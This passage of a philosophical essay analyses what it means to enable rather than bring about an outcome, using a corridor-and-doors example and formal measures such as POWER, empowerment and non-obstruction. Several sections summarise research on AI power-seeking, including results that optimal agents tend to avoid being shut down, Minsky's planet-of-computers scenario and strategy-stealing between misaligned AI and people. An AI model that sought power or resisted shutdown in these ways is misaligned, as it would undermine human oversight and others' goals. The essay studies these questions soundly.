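The second condition excludes rooms 7 and 8, which Bea could have entered anyway. A weaker condition would require only that Al had some alternative that would have left her unable to ensure S. Lorini and Sartor use a clause of this kind to define a strong form of influence, but it is too broad to define enabling. Under it, anyone who could have padlocked the park this morning but didn't would have enabled every picnic there. Comparing Al's action with waiting also has a drawback. If a caretaker was about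 to unlock the same doors, Al enables nothing by unlocking them himself.

The first condition is less strict than it may look, because we can choose the outcome to suit the case. When a doctor prescribes a drug that works 60% of the time, the patient becomes able to ensure that she has a 60% chance of recovering, so the doctor has still enabled something.

The definition works less well when one person is both enabler and chooser. Benson-Tilsen thought that a step along a path was mere progress, and the definition gives the same result. A walker who pauses can still ensure that she gets to the end eventually, so taking a step doesn't enable the rest of the walk. Belnap has a similar case, a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes but could have dropped out at any moment. No single choice guarantees the result, so Belnap counts the whole chain of choices as bringing it about. But the reasoning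 about the walker also applies to a speed cuber who inspects her cube. If there is no deadline, she could have inspected it later and still solved it. The definition therefore doesn't explain why inspecting a cube feels like preparation and taking a step does not.

### Forging a hammer

Benson-Tilsen doubts the distinction partly because enabling something always also involves bringing something about. In Benson-Tilsen's example, making a hammer makes it possible to build a house, but somebody has to forge the hammerhead, and forging is clearly doing something.

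The objection is correct, and the definition implies it. Its first condition begins with "Al sees to it that", and the second ensures that what he sees to was not already settled. So nobody enables anything without bringing something about. The smith brings about a piece of shaped steel and a fact about what a builder can do. He doesn't bring about a house, because the builder may not build one.

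An agent can bring about a fact of this kind. Belnap argues that any sentence can follow "sees to it that", including one about somebody's actions. He also shows that seeing to one thing does not mean seeing to everything that follows from it. For example, a nurse who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not see to it that there is an injured man.

So the objection shows that no activity only enables outcomes, but it still allows a distinction between the outcomes of a single activity, such as a lock turning and Bea being in room 1.

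The objection has more force against the hope that enabling is safe, because the definition doesn't limit what else the enabler brings about. A smith may burn down half a forest for charcoal. Someone can also enable a large effect while bringing about only small ones, as when a locksmith opens a vault by moving a bolt. But an ability can itself be a large effect. If somebody publishes the combination of every vault in the country, banks will move their money before anyone has stolen anything.

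### When Al can predict Bea

Suppose Al knows that Bea wants to be in room 1. Three of his four acts now end with her there. By the definition, he still only enables that outcome when he unlocks a door, because the tree still contains histories in which she walks into room 8. This looks like a loophole, because a con artist who arranges the options so that his victim is certain to pick the one he wants could say that he was merely enabling that choice.

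Lorini and Sartor prove that we cannot close this loophole in stit logic by describing Al as seeing to it that Bea chooses room 1. If he saw to it that she deliberatively entered room 1, she would enter it on every remaining history, so her entering it would be settled by the time she chose. But an agent deliberatively sees to something only if it is not settled. So no agent can see to it that another agent deliberatively sees to something.

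They add preferences to the logic instead. They call a choice rational if it fits the agent's preferences among her options. One agent influences another to do something if he sees to it that every rational choice of hers will lead her to do it, while leaving her able to do otherwise. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. The second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, he influences the second to eat the banana, although she could still eat the pear.

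By this definition, Al influences Bea to enter room 1 both when he unlocks every door and when he unlocks only door 1. He does not influence her when he carries her in, because she has no alternative. But influence is too broad to explain what is objectionable about the con artist, because a host who puts out every dish in the kitchen also influences a guest to take her favourite.

What would have happened if Bea had wanted room 5? Suppose she takes the lowest-numbered open room whenever she can't have the one she wants.

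| What Al does | Room if Bea wants 1 | Room if Bea wants 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 7 | 7 |
| Unlocks every door | 1 | 5 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result depends on what Bea wants only if Al unlocks every door. If he unlocks only door 1, she goes to room 1 in both cases, and the same is true of the doors his other keys open. If he waits, she ends up in room 7. Al can therefore put her in any of seven rooms by choosing which options she has. This is steering, even though she picks freely from those options at every stage.

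The table assumes that Al would have unlocked door 1 whatever Bea wanted. If he unlocked it because she asked for room 1, and would have unlocked door 5 if she had asked for room 5, he was serving her. The act, the open doors and the room she enters are the same in both cases, so to know whether he steered her, we have to know how he would have responded to different wishes. A taxi driver also serves his passenger, because he would have taken her elsewhere if she had asked, even though he brings about her arrival.

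We can draw a branch for every door that would let Bea in if she tried it, even if Al knows which one she will try. Someone might object that if Bea is perfectly predictable, the histories in which she enters room 8 don't belong on the tree. Belnap takes the branches to be objective, and on that reading a deterministic world has only one history, so nobody in it ever brings anything about, because everything is already settled. But Yudkowsky (2008), in a comment under *Possibility and Could-ness*, argues that someone can make a choice even if it was physically impossible for them to choose differently. Lorini and Sartor similarly follow the philosopher G. E. Moore, for whom "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to.

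What Bea could do may therefore differ from what she would do. Moral philosophers disagree about which matters when judging a first step. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes a case in which a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. It would be best if she agreed and then wrote the review, but if she agrees, she will not write it and the student will get no job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. Possibilists think she should agree because she could then write the review, while actualists think she should decline because she would not write it.

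The definition of enabling concerns what the chooser could do. The student enables the professor to review the paper by sending it, even if she never opens the file. But if he knows that she rarely reads what she is sent, and he could have sent it to somebody reliable instead, he has made a bad decision. So an enabler who can predict the chooser is responsible for what she will do with an option, and can't defend himself by saying that she could have used it better.

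### Offers, threats and persuasion

Lorini and Sartor also count changing someone's payoffs, such as with rewards or punishments, as a way to influence them. The definition of enabling separates rewards from punishments if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Suppose every door is open and Al offers Bea £100 to enter room 1. She could already enter room 1, but he has enabled her to be there with an extra £100. If he instead threatens to fine her £100 for entering any other room, he enables nothing and takes away her ability to be in, for example, room 5 without losing money.

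Both the offer and the threat may send a predictable Bea to room 1, but only the offer leaves her able to ensure everything she could ensure before. Not every offer is harmless, though. If Al first locks all the good rooms and then offers to sell her a key, she is still worse off than if he had stayed away, so it matters which moment we compare the offer with.

Persuasion doesn't change the doors or the payoffs. If Al talks Bea into preferring room 1, she can ensure the same outcomes as before, but she chooses differently. By the definition, he has neither enabled her to be in room 1 nor brought it about. Whether he steered her depends on what would have happened if she had wanted room 5 before he spoke. If he would have talked her out of it, the room she ends up in depends on his wishes rather than on her original ones.

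Telling Bea something true is often different. If she doesn't know that door 5 is open, she has the causal ability to enter room 5 but may not have the epistemic ability, which Al can give her by telling her. If he falsely tells her that the door is locked, she loses that ability. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc et al., 2021) treats both persuasion and deception as forms of influence, which is reasonable, since both work by changing what someone believes. But only some changes of belief add to what a person can knowingly do, and persuasiveness alone doesn't show which ones do.

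### Causes and enabling conditions

Lawyers and psychologists draw a similar line between causes and the conditions that allow them to work. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary people and courts treat abnormal events and voluntary human acts as causes, and the normal background as mere conditions. Oxygen is a condition of most fires, but if it leaks into a factory process that normally excludes it and a fire starts, people call the oxygen the cause. They also held that when someone freely and deliberately exploits an opportunity that another person created, we usually trace the harm back only to the person who exploited it.

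Their rule about voluntary acts gives the same answer as the tree when Al opens a door and Bea walks through. But the law sometimes still holds the first person responsible. Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, use stit logic to define the responsibility an agent has for causing somebody else's violation. They intend it to capture the core of accomplice liability. A person can therefore be responsible for a theft that, in the strict logic, only the thief brought about.

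Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick (1991), in *Causes versus Enabling Conditions*, explained the distinction statistically. A cause is a factor whose presence makes the effect more likely within the set of cases people have in mind. An enabling condition is present in every case in that set, but makes the effect more likely in some wider set. On this account, Al's unlocking the door can be either. If Bea tries door 1 every morning and gets in only on days when Al has unlocked it, his unlocking is the cause. If he unlocks it every day and she only sometimes wants to go in, his unlocking is an enabling condition and her decision to go in is the cause.

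Phillip Wolff's *Representing Causation* (2007) looks at forces instead. In one experiment, people watched animations of a boat in a pool, with a bank of fans blowing on it. A physics simulator calculated the boat's path from the forces on it. After each animation, people chose the description that fitted best, for example that the fans had caused the boat to hit a cone, helped it to hit the cone, or prevented it from hitting the cone. They tended to choose "caused" when the boat had been heading elsewhere and the fans pushed it into the cone. They tended to choose "helped", which Wolff groups with "enabled", when the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans pushed the same way.

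Other experiments in the paper extended the account to people, whose wishes play the role of the boat's engine. Suppose Bea wants to be in room 1 and Al carries her there. On Wolff's account he helps her, because he acts in line with her wishes. But under the tree definition he brings about the outcome, because she would have ended up in room 1 even if she had changed her mind on the way. Wolff's pattern may explain why doing what somebody wants can feel like enabling, even when it leaves her no choice, but it is a poor guide to safety, because her wishes may change after it is too late to act on them.

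### Actions that were not on the tree

All of these definitions assume that somebody can draw the whole tree in advance. The door Al opens already exists, and the room behind it already has a number. Many of the most important cases of enabling don't fit this assumption. Benson-Tilsen suggests that possible actions, policies and worlds have to be constructed, and so can be expanded. He calls this "expanding actionspace" and thinks it may be the best example of making things possible.

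His lens maker example shows the difficulty. Suppose we draw a tree of every movement her hands could make. In one history on the tree, she happens to combine two kinds of glass so that the coloured blurring cancels out. She therefore had the causal ability to make a good lens before anyone thought of chromatic dispersion, which would mean that whoever came up with the concept did not enable her to make one. That conclusion is wrong for the same reason it would be wrong to say that someone without the code can open the safe.

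Epistemic ability gives a better answer. Without the concept, she knows of no procedure that will reliably give her a clear lens, and with it she may be able to find one. But this answer works only because we have the concept and can already describe the lens she is trying to make. When someone introduces a concept, usually neither they nor the people who will use it can list what those people will do with it.

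Alternatively, we could draw only the options that the lens maker can think of, then draw a new tree with more branches when she learns the concept. The second condition of the definition then becomes hard to apply, because it depends on whether she could have ensured a certain outcome without the concept, and the old tree may not contain that outcome. *Cartesian Frames* has a way of comparing two situations with different options, but both have to use the same set of possible worlds. This makes it easy to add a new row to Bea's table, but much harder to add a room that nobody in the corridor has thought of.

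## Whether enabling is what helps many goals at once

The tree definition deals with one outcome at a time, such as Bea being in room 3. Benson-Tilsen also suggests looking at how many outcomes an act helps with. Enabling would then lower the optimisation still needed to reach many different goal-states, while bringing about would lower it for only a few. A pile of timber is some help to anyone who wants a shed, a boat or a fire. Once somebody has built the shed, the timber is much less use to anyone who wanted the boat.

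In the corridor, suppose each goal is for Bea to be in one particular room, and that she heads for that room if it is open. The table compares each act with waiting.

| What Al does | Rooms that become reachable | Rooms that stop being reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks every door | 6 | 0 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 1 | 2 |

Unlocking every door looks like enabling by this criterion. But the criterion doesn't distinguish unlocking door 1 from carrying Bea, since each helps with exactly one goal. They differ because carrying her also puts two rooms out of reach. A better criterion would be that enabling makes some goals easier and none harder.

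Even with that repair, helping many goals and leaving the outcome to somebody else are different properties. A locksmith who cuts the only key to a safe helps with little except opening it, but the owner still decides whether to open it. A government that drains a marsh brings about a dry plain whatever anyone does next, and the plain is useful to farmers, house builders and railway companies, though not to people who valued the marsh for its wildlife.

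### A chooser who picks badly

The table assumed that Bea can find her way to the right room. Suppose instead that she picks at random among the open ones. Under the probabilistic version of Yudkowsky's measure, if she has probability p of ending up in the target room, −log₂(p) bits of optimisation are still needed.

| What Al does | Bits remaining to room 1 | To room 3 | To room 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
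| Waits | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Unlocks every door | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1.58 | infinite | 1.58 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Unlocking every door now makes room 7 harder to reach. Bea's chance of entering it falls from one in two to one in eight, so the remaining difficulty rises from 1 bit to 3. The same happens to room 8. Unlocking every door is no longer enabling by the repaired criterion, because it makes two goals harder.

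If Bea picks competently, she loses nothing, because zero bits remain for every open room, however many others are open. Most people are somewhere between picking competently and picking at random. If Bea goes to room 7 on purpose nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, unlocking every door lowers her chance of getting there from 95% to about 91%, a loss of only 0.06 bits. So whether an act makes any goal harder depends on who will be using the options.

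### The average over goals

Instead of counting goals, we can average over them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their formal measure of it in capitals. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Then

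POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

If Bea stays in whichever room she enters, her POWER in the corridor is the average value of the best open room. Suppose each room's value to her is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With n rooms open, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

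| What Al does | Average if Bea picks the best open room | Average if Bea picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Unlocks every door | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This measure does better than counting the goals helped, because it distinguishes the two acts. Compared with waiting, unlocking door 1 raises Bea's POWER and carrying her lowers it. The measure also shows diminishing returns, since the first extra door adds 1/12 to the average and the sixth adds 1/72.

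The last column shows how much the value of each act depends on the chooser. If Bea picks at random, all four acts are worth the same, and Al does no more for her than if he had stayed at home. Turner and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their own definition. A given person could take some course of action that includes buying a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say she has the power to win the lottery.

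They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible behaviour with the behaviour the agent would actually come up with for each goal. In their example, an agent chooses between a left branch with two end states, both easy to find, and a right branch with three. Two of the three are hard to find because each requires picking a single action from an astronomical number of others. An agent that knew everything would have more POWER on the right, but one that had been exploring for any reasonable length of time would have more on the left.

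The agent in the example gains power as it learns, although its surroundings stay the same. If each end state's value is again a random number between 0 and 1, the value it gets averages 1/2 when it knows nothing, 3/4 when it can find three end states, and 5/6 when it can find all five. Counting this gain as power suits cases such as the lens maker, whose new concept improves the plans she can find, and it also lets a teacher count as an enabler.

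### Why most goals favour open doors

Turner and colleagues also proved conditions under which an agent will tend to prefer more options. POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If Bea's only possible goal is to be in room 1, for example, she has maximum POWER when shut in room 1. To deal with this, they take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare two situations under each shuffle, treating each result as a vote.

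For example, suppose one room is worth 1 to Bea and the other seven are worth nothing. This goal has eight versions, one for each room. Waiting is better for her than being carried into room 1 in two versions, where she wants room 7 or room 8, and worse in only one. The two options are tied in the other five.

Their first result compares the POWER of two situations. If the options in one include a relabelled copy of all the options in the other that could be uniquely best for some goal, then at least as many assignments of rewards give the first situation more POWER as give it less. The proof pairs up the assignments by swapping labels, which turns each one that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set. Under some further conditions, an action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal.

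A third result is that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the part of the environment with the larger set of possible long-run patterns. For most reward functions, such an agent therefore avoids a state it can never leave, such as being shut down. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

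The theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and Turner and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. An action that gives more POWER is also not always the better choice. In one of their examples, one route leads to three possible end states and another leads to only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the first route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent whose favourite is one of the two shared states gets there sooner by the second route.

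These results make it harder to defend the idea that enabling is the safer activity. If enabling means making many goals easier, then an agent that enables its own later self is seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense, and they think it may do so at everyone else's expense. Generality alone can't be what makes enabling seem safe, and who gets the options matters at least as much.

### What economists have made of menus

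Economists studied the value of options long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) considers a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later. She thinks a set is at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Someone who knew what she would pick would not have this strict preference, because one of the two sets would already contain her pick. Kreps showed that a person with these preferences behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

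Suppose Bea is equally likely to want room 1 or room 5 tomorrow, and gets a value of 1 if she has the room she wants and 0 otherwise. Having only door 1 or only door 5 open has an expected value of 1/2 to her, while having both open has an expected value of 1. POWER works the same way, but averages over reward functions instead of Bea's possible tastes.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, left tastes out altogether and asked how much freedom a set of options offers. They proposed three axioms, which Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, lists as indifference between no-choice situations, strict monotonicity and independence:

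- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Together, these harmless-looking axioms force us to rank sets by counting the options, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive. In the corridor, the first axiom implies that room 1 alone offers as much freedom as room 7 alone. Add room 2 to both, and rooms 1 and 2 offer as much as rooms 7 and 2. Room 2 alone also offers as much as room 8 alone, and adding room 7 to both makes rooms 7 and 2 equal to rooms 7 and 8. So the two best rooms offer as much freedom as the two worst. By the other two axioms, adding any third room to either pair gives more freedom than both pairs, however bad that room is.

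The usual objection to counting options is that it ignores what they are worth. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of this literature, Foster (2010) calls the method profoundly arbitrary. The count also depends on how we divide up the options. If Al hangs a curtain across room 8 and calls the halves 8a and 8b, Bea has one more option by the count, but she has gained nothing she would notice.

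An alternative is to value a set of options by the best one. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By this measure, she is as well placed if she can only become a civil engineer as she is if she picks civil engineering from a wide range of good occupations. The measure takes account of quality but, like the measures of optimisation, it gives the same score to unlocking door 1 and carrying Bea in if everyone knows that she wants room 1.

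Foster also discusses a method between these two. If Jill might have any of several preferences, we can say that one set offers at least as much freedom as another when its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. If Bea's first choice could only be room 1 or room 5, opening those two doors gives her as much freedom as opening all eight. If she might have any preference at all, one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains every option in the other, so most pairs of sets are impossible to compare.

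Kenneth Arrow suggested giving each possible preference a probability and averaging, which makes every pair comparable. But Foster notes that if all preferences are equally likely, this can reduce to counting again. This happens with the averages for Al's four acts. Because n/(n + 1) depends only on the number of open rooms, POWER with independent uniform values ranks the acts in the same order as a count, and gives rooms 6, 7 and 8 the same score as rooms 1, 2 and 3. The assumption of independence also makes the curtain seem to help. The two halves of room 8 would be worth about the same to Bea, so the second half would add almost nothing to an average that took account of this.

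Somebody might reply that having a choice is good in itself, whatever the options are worth. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* presents five plausible conditions for this view and argues that they conflict. One condition is that adding an option never reduces the value of the choice. Another is that adding an option does not increase that value if any rational person must like the new option less than those already available.

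Trouble can arise in the corridor if we read the second of these as covering any option that everybody would rank below one already open. Suppose everyone likes room 1 best, but people reasonably disagree about rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 3 and 4 together offer a choice worth having, while room 1 alone offers none. On this reading, opening door 3 and then door 4 alongside room 1 adds nothing, since everybody would still choose room 1. But the resulting set contains rooms 3 and 4, so it should offer at least as much choice as those two alone.

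### Two machines that no ranking can settle

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much we can conclude about agents that maximise expected utility without knowing their goals. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. He treats the agent's goals as random, in a sense meant to capture complete ignorance about them. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a set of goals more or less likely, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

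In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries than the smaller one. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because it can shift a little more probability toward whatever it wants. Having more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, can have this effect.

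Free information fits the simplest case too. A person who learns something can ignore it and act as she would have anyway, so the set of lotteries available to her never shrinks. Gaining understanding is therefore less likely to make some goal harder than most physical preparation is. For example, timber that a builder has cut to length for one house is less useful for the next, while his knowledge of roofs remains just as useful.

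The options in the corridor are unusually easy to rank in this way, because unlocking every door gives Bea everything that unlocking only door 1 would, and unlocking door 1 gives her everything that waiting or being carried would. But Tarsney concedes that most real choices, if not all, involve trade-offs, where each option closes off something that another leaves open. For example, a tutor with one free hour can teach welding or French, but not both.

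One reply is to compare the sets after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. Waiting then beats being carried into room 1, because it leaves two rooms reachable rather than one, whichever rooms they are. Tarsney shows that, in general, this guarantees only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. The two choices may be equally likely.

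He then proves that no ranking of this sort can cover every case. We can apply his proof to the corridor by giving Al two machines that each send Bea to one of the eight rooms at random. The veto machine lets her rule out one room and gives each of the other seven an equal chance. The loaded machine gives the room she picks a 30% chance and each of the others 10%.

Suppose Bea would be happy in any room except one. With the veto machine she is certain to avoid that room, and with the loaded machine she has only a 90% chance. Now suppose she would be happy in only one room. With the veto machine she gets it about 14% of the time, and with the loaded machine 30%. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. Al could be completely ignorant of which rooms Bea likes in either case, so Al can't work out from that ignorance which machine helps with more goals.

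The loaded machine has higher POWER than the veto machine if the value of each room is again uniform and independent. It is worth 0.578 to Bea on average, compared with 0.556 for the veto machine. But this ranking depends on the uniform distribution, and choosing it means assuming how hard Bea is to please. A different distribution that also treats all the rooms alike would reverse the order.

The phrase "many goals" in Benson-Tilsen's criterion has a clear meaning only when an act adds to what the chooser can do and takes nothing away. Such an act helps with at least as many goals however we weight them. For any other act, somebody has to say which goals count and by how much. The tree definition avoids this difficulty because it concerns enabling a named outcome. It seems better to use the tree definition to decide whether an act is enabling, and generality to measure how broadly it enables.

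Tarsney does identify one position that is better than all others for practically any goals. He calls it absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Al gives Bea absolute power over the eight rooms when he unlocks every door, which is one reason the criterion looks so good in the corridor example.

The criterion also doesn't specify whose goals count. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would go along with whatever any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly reduces another's. If somebody else wanted room 1 to himself, Al has made that goal harder by letting Bea in. Turner and colleagues mention a more extreme case, Marvin Minsky's idea that a machine set to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into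 computers. An observer who counted only the machine's goals would classify this as enabling, because the computers would help the machine with a great many goals, even though nearly all of everyone else's goals would become unreachable.

### Work that somebody else could take over

Benson-Tilsen lists "stealability" separately from generality, but the ideas are close. He suggests that enabling is whatever is amenable to strategy stealing, a term from game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

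Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount. Their influence has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to use it for. The assumption is plausible to the extent that very different plans start out alike. Someone who wants to fill the world with statues and someone who wants to cure every disease would both begin by acquiring money, knowledge and allies.

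Several of the ways Christiano thought the assumption might fail bear on enabling. It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to check, and easier to coordinate large groups around simple goals. Some goals require keeping fragile humans alive, which uses resources that a competitor without that concern could spend elsewhere. An agent willing to threaten destruction can also gain from a threat that others wouldn't benefit from copying, because one side's loss is not always the other's gain.

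If these exceptions are real, even all-purpose resources are not equally useful for all purposes. A factory manager who wants more bolts per hour benefits greatly from a tireless assistant that pursues any target it can measure. A headteacher who wants her pupils to grow up wise benefits less. The assistant's maker has enabled both of them, but the manager more, without choosing to favour either goal.

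Stealability has a further problem as a test of enabling, because it doesn't specify whether the thief steals the method or the product. If the thief steals the method, carrying Bea is as easy to steal as unlocking doors, since someone with Al's keys who wanted her in room 5 could carry her there. Bringing about an outcome would then pass a test meant to pick out enabling. If the thief steals the product, the test gives the expected answer. A stranger who arrives after Al has unlocked every door can use his work to get Bea into whichever room the stranger prefers, but if Al has already shut Bea in room 1, his work is useful only to a stranger who also wanted her there.

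Under the product version, we can check for generality by asking how much of an unfinished work a person with different aims would have to redo if she took it over. She could keep most of a half-written dictionary but little of a half-finished portrait of the first owner's mother. The answer still depends on which different aims we imagine, so Tarsney's result applies to this test too.

### Means and ends

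Benson-Tilsen also draws a related distinction between instrumental values, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and terminal values, which it pursues for their own sake. He describes instrumental goals as ones an agent pursues to make terminal goals possible. If enabling were simply the pursuit of instrumental goals, the puzzle would be much easier, since philosophers and economists have long distinguished means from ends.

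The distinction between means and ends often lines up with the distinction between enabling an outcome and bringing it about, but neither implies the other. Suppose Al carries Bea into room 1 to win a bet. Her being there is only a means to him, but he has fully brought it about. Similarly, when people commit murder for an inheritance, the victim's death is a means to the money, but nobody would say they merely made it possible.

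Enabling can also be an end. Foster describes an approach on which having more options is valuable in itself, whatever the person chooses. A parent who accepts this approach may want her daughter to be able to become an engineer or a teacher, and not mind which she becomes. Paying for the daughter's education then achieves what the parent wanted, even if the daughter takes up neither career.

Whether a goal is instrumental depends on why the agent pursues it, while the tree definition depends on what the act settles and what it leaves for someone else to decide. Al might unlock every door because he wants Bea in room 1, because he wants her to have the choice, or because he enjoys turning keys. In each case he enables her to enter six more rooms. His reasons help predict what he will do if she heads for room 8.

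## Whether enabling is what gives another agent control

A lift that stops at random floors can take its passenger anywhere in the building, but she can't choose where she gets out. If an engineer connects the buttons, she can reach the same floors as before, but the engineer has enabled her to choose among them. Counting the possible outcomes misses this change. Benson-Tilsen lists a criterion that captures it, on which enabling is whatever makes things more useful for an agent to use. He describes this as an increase in programmability, instructability, controllability and empowerment.

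Benson-Tilsen also applies the idea to corrigible AI systems, which people can correct or switch off without the system resisting or manipulating them. He suggests that one kind of corrigible system would widen the options of its principal, the person it works for, and leave the choice to her. His wording leaves open whether she acts on an option herself or only chooses what the system should do. In the second case, a helper can be very easy to instruct and still bring about a great deal. If Al makes a binding promise to carry Bea to any room she names, he enables her by making the promise and, like the taxi driver, brings about her arrival by keeping it.

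### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions as the input and what it later observes as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry. In the notation of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), slightly simplified,

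empowerment = maximum over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, Oₙ is the observation that follows them, and p is a way of randomising the actions. I is the mutual information, which for actions A and an observation O is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the agent will observe, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. The randomisation that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate the capacity. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, an agent driven by empowerment would not choose its actions this way. Bea's empowerment therefore does not depend on what she wants or ends up doing.

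*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) says that an agent's empowerment is zero if its actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if it can pick any one of N distinguishable outcomes. For Bea's choice of room, this gives the following figures.

| What Al does | Rooms Bea can choose | Bea's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 2 | 1 |
| Unlocks every door | 8 | 3 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 3 | 1.58 |
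| Carries Bea into room 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlocking door 1 and carrying Bea both make room 1 reachable, but unlocking the door raises her control and carrying her removes it, so empowerment ranks the two actions as one would hope. In a building with eight floors, an engineer who connects the lift buttons raises the passenger's empowerment from 0 to 3 bits. People also seem to notice how much empowerment they have. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more of it.

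Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose only doors 7 and 8 are open and Bea ends up in the wrong room one time in ten. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, although she still gets the room she wants 90% of the time. If she ended up in the wrong room half the time, it would be zero. But if she *always* ended up in the wrong room, it would be 1 bit again, because her actions would fully determine the outcome.

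The two machines used earlier to illustrate Tarsney's proof are so noisy that they give their user very little control. She gets 0.19 bits from the veto machine, which lets her rule out one room, and 0.15 bits from the loaded machine, which gives her chosen room a 30% chance. POWER with uniform values instead ranked the loaded machine higher.

The number of bits also depends on the time horizon. If all eight doors are open but Bea can reach only the nearest three within a minute and all eight within ten, she has 1.58 bits over one minute and 3 bits over ten. A helper that looks only a minute ahead might open a nearby cupboard for her and leave a distant exit locked.

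We also have to decide whether to count only where she ends up, as Klyubin and his colleagues did, or the whole path. If she picks a room three times in a row, she can follow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, which is 9 bits, though she still finishes in one of eight rooms. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the whole path, and the upper limit on its measure grows in proportion to the number of steps.

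### Staying out of the way

Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, proposed a more modest condition for AI systems, called non-obstruction. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

how well the person would do at P with the system on ≥ how well she would do at P with it off

Both sides assume that Bea pursues P with the abilities she actually has. If she is competent, Al meets the condition by unlocking doors or by staying at home. He breaks it by carrying her into room 1, because she might have wanted room 7. Non-obstruction keeps the repaired generality criterion's requirement to make no goal harder, but drops the requirement to make any goal easier.

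This makes non-obstruction very different from maximising options. Suppose Al can open doors 1 to 6 only by bricking up room 7. Doing so raises Bea's empowerment from 1 bit to 2.81 bits, so a helper that maximises empowerment will do it. A non-obstructive helper will not if wanting room 7 is among the goals in the set, because gains for the other six goals cannot offset a loss for that one.

The choice of set matters because a helper should be willing to obstruct torturers. The comparison with the system switched off can also mislead. If a caretaker is about to lock Bea in a cellar, Al can lock her in himself without this counting as obstruction, because she would have been no better off without him.

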